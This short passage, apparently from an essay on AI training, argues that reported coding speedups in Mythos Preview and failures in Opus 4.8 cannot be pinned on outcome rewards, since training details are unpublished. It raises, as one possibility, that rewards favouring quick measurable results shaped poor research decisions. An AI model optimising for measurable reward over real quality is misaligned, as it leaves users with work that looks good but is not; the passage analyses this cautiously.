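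Neither Anthropic's speedups nor the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found can be attributed to outcome rewards, because the published accounts do not describe how the models were trained, and successive models may differ in size, data and many other parts of their training. Mythos Preview may have been trained on similar code with measured speed as the reward, or it may simply be better at programming. Likewise, Opus 4.8's poor research decisions could come from rewards that favored quick, measurable results, or from a weakness that such training never addressed.
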